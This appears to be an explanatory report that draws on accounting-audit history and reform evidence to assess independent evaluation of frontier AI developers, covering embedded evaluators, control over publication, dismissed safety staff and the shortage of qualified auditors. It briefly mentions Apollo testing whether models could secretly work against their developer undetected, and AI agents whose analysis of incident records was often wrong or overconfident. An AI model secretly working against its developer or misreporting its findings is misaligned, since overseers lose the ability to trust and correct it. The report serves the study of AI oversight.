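Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the next year a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist. Enron had provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the firm's size did not protect its judgement, probably because the partners in charge of the account had far more to lose than the firm did.

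The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It put the board's audit committee, instead of the executives, in charge of hiring the auditor, and limited the lead partner to five years on a company's audit. It also created the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms and can fine them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

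PCAOB inspectors record a serious ("Part I.A") deficiency when an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the four largest firms. The other figures in the table come from the Ohio Society of CPAs' *PCAOB report notes significant audit improvement across largest accounting firms* (2025), Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) and Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026). The rows use slightly different definitions.

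| Share of inspected audits with serious faults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest US firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| All firms in the PCAOB's main programme | 46% | 39% | – |
| Audits of US brokerage firms | – | Over 75% | 66% |
| Canadian audit files | 34% | 24% | 23% |

A deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors also tend to pick riskier audits, so the rates don't describe all audits.

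The drop to 8% is hard to interpret. Deloitte and EY each had a deficiency rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports that PCAOB staff saw improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that earlier trends would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and criticizes the PCAOB for not explaining the difference.

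The PCAOB and the securities regulator brought a third fewer cases against auditors in 2025 than in 2024, and total penalties fell by two thirds, to $17.9 million (Brattle Group, *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025*, 2026). The PCAOB brought most of its 2025 cases before its chair resigned in July. The decline alone can't show whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient.

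In 2024, after two decades of inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, one in five inspected audits by the largest accounting firms still had a serious deficiency. AI auditors lack the detailed standards and long experience those firms had, and no equivalent body inspects their work.

### Accenture and METR

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as the first. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

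Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude, so a damaging report on the model could hurt Accenture's own sales.

Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so other evaluators could examine the same models and might contradict Accenture.

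On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. As AFP quotes it, evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have "other significant commercial business with them", or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business.

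The letter's conditions are not especially strict, since the passage AFP quotes would let a developer pay a flat fee and decline to renew the contract after a bad report. The conditions may also suit some of the people behind the letter, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* attributes to a group of evaluators, who might compete with Accenture for the work.

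METR avoids the problem of fees. According to AFP, it says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was discussing embedded work at Anthropic at its own expense. Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. But critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could make an evaluator more sympathetic to one developer than to its competitors. METR also depends on developers for access, so a company could punish a harsh report by not inviting it back.

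### Control over access and publication

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors.

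Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

A right to approve reports is much more damaging than a right to redact them. If a developer approves nine reports and blocks a tenth, the public sees nine acceptable results and may not know the tenth exists. Readers of a redacted report can at least see that something is missing.

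On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approved of the choices but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This improves on the ordinary letter of representations, which readers never see.

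Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and chooses which employees they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is sound. An auditor who can speak only to people the client has selected will struggle to discover a failure the client wants to hide.

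Goodfire will help OpenAI debug models and improve their alignment, as well as assess them. If it later assesses a model it helped to fix, it will be reviewing its own work.

Working inside a company can also weaken an auditor's judgement. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, told Krywko that giving evaluators a desk among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo made the same point about evaluators who make friends at the company's Friday drinks, but he also insisted that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating evaluators between companies could limit these friendships but would make developers worry more about trade secrets.

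### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ, gives both sides.

Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave the reason only verbally, as "the way I communicated with METR", and provided no details. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had implied a leak of company secrets, but Balesni denied sharing any. Wang, by contrast, said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which Wang had once needed for work and could not get the IT department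 to remove.

OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* printed in full, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the three on preserving people's ability to monitor its models and remained committed to outside assessment. METR declined to comment to NPR.

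The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the former employees can't prove what the company told them in private. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person also talks to evaluators.

The dismissals could make evaluations less informative even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably say less. A developer could reduce that fear by agreeing with the evaluator on written rules for what staff may discuss, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator.

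### Who is able to do the work

The White House Accord does not address auditors' qualifications or independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The gap is real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if accreditation became compulsory.

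Desai also argues that people who test models and people who audit controls have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the whole job. No public register lists the firms that have both sets of skills.

| Candidates | What they offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce | Experience of testing frontier models | Small teams, and little experience of formal assurance opinions |
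| Accounting and certification firms | Established rules on evidence, independence and quality review | Little public record of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities |
| Accenture | Large staff and an AI specialist business | Commercial ties to a developer it evaluates |

Few organisations, if any, have published both a demanding test of a frontier model and a formal assurance opinion on a developer's safety claims. Firms can combine their skills, as in the AICPA's pilot, but each must judge whether the other's work is good enough to rely on.

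Apollo's project at OpenAI, which takes six people four months, gives a rough idea of the staff required. Doing the same at all six companies that signed the Accord would take 12 people for a year, or 36 people for four months if every company wanted its assessment at the same time. That seems manageable, but Apollo is examining only whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. If a full audit covered ten subjects of similar size, the six companies would need 120 auditors for a year, or 360 for four months.

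Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Developers can usually pay those experts more than auditors can. According to Reuters, one restriction under discussion would stop evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. That would worsen the shortage of experts available for audits.

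AI could do some of the audit work, but it introduces errors. METR and Redwood had a total of six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Evidence | Main difficulty in AI |
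|---|---|---|
| A public overseer that inspects auditors | US deficiency rates fell, but with no comparison group; back-checks were part of the Gujarat package | Inspectors would need the same scarce skills |
| Accreditation | Gujarat's auditors were certified, and 29% of readings were still false reports of compliance | Nobody has agreed what an AI auditor must know |
| Payment from a common fund | Part of the Gujarat package, which cut false reports by about 80% | Someone has to make developers pay in |
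| Rotation of auditors | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | There are few firms to rotate between |
| Liability for auditors | Accuracy pay seemed to help in Gujarat; the existing threat of losing certification had not been enough | Small nonprofits could not pay large damages |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Mostly case histories and the opinions of people who oversee audits | Many AI risks involve no breach of law |

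Accreditation and rotation of auditors would be the easiest measures to introduce, but Gujarat already had both when its audits were failing. They could still be worth having, since accreditation can exclude people who don't know how to run a test. However, an accredited auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client.

A common fund addresses that problem more directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Contributions would have to be compulsory, or developers could stop paying after an unwelcome report. The fund's managers could also develop favourites, so assigning assessors at random would be safer than letting the managers choose.

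Experience with liability suggests that small penalties applied often may work better than severe ones applied rarely. Gujarat's regulator could end an auditor's business over a false report, yet false reports were routine. Under the reform, the best-paid auditors earned only about $350 more per audit than the worst-paid, but the back-checks meant inaccurate auditors would probably lose money. Very severe penalties can also reduce the choice of auditors, as happened when Andersen's collapse cut the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. Illinois has no penalty for a careless AI auditor.

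Whistleblowers can reveal what the client has kept from the auditor. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that, in interviews with more than 250 audit committee chairs, discussions of fraud focused on hotlines as a key way to detect it, though this is opinion based on experience. Whistleblowers need protection most when they have to take a warning outside the company. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the company's chairman about its accounting roughly four months before the bankruptcy, but the public learned of her warning only afterwards.

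In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow because they cover illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks'* reprints their letter. The new state laws have made some risky conduct illegal, such as breaking a published safety framework. They give less protection to an employee who thinks the framework itself is too weak.

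The remedy with the best evidence is therefore the whole Gujarat package. For AI, a fund would assign each developer an auditor at random from a qualified list and pay the auditor a flat fee. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the auditor's checks without warning, and the auditor's pay would depend partly on how well the results matched. Legislators could require this for test scores and incident counts without waiting for agreement on how to judge overall safety. The biggest practical obstacle is that the field is small. If only four organisations qualify, the people who repeat an auditor's work will probably know the auditor, and may expect the auditor to check theirs next year.
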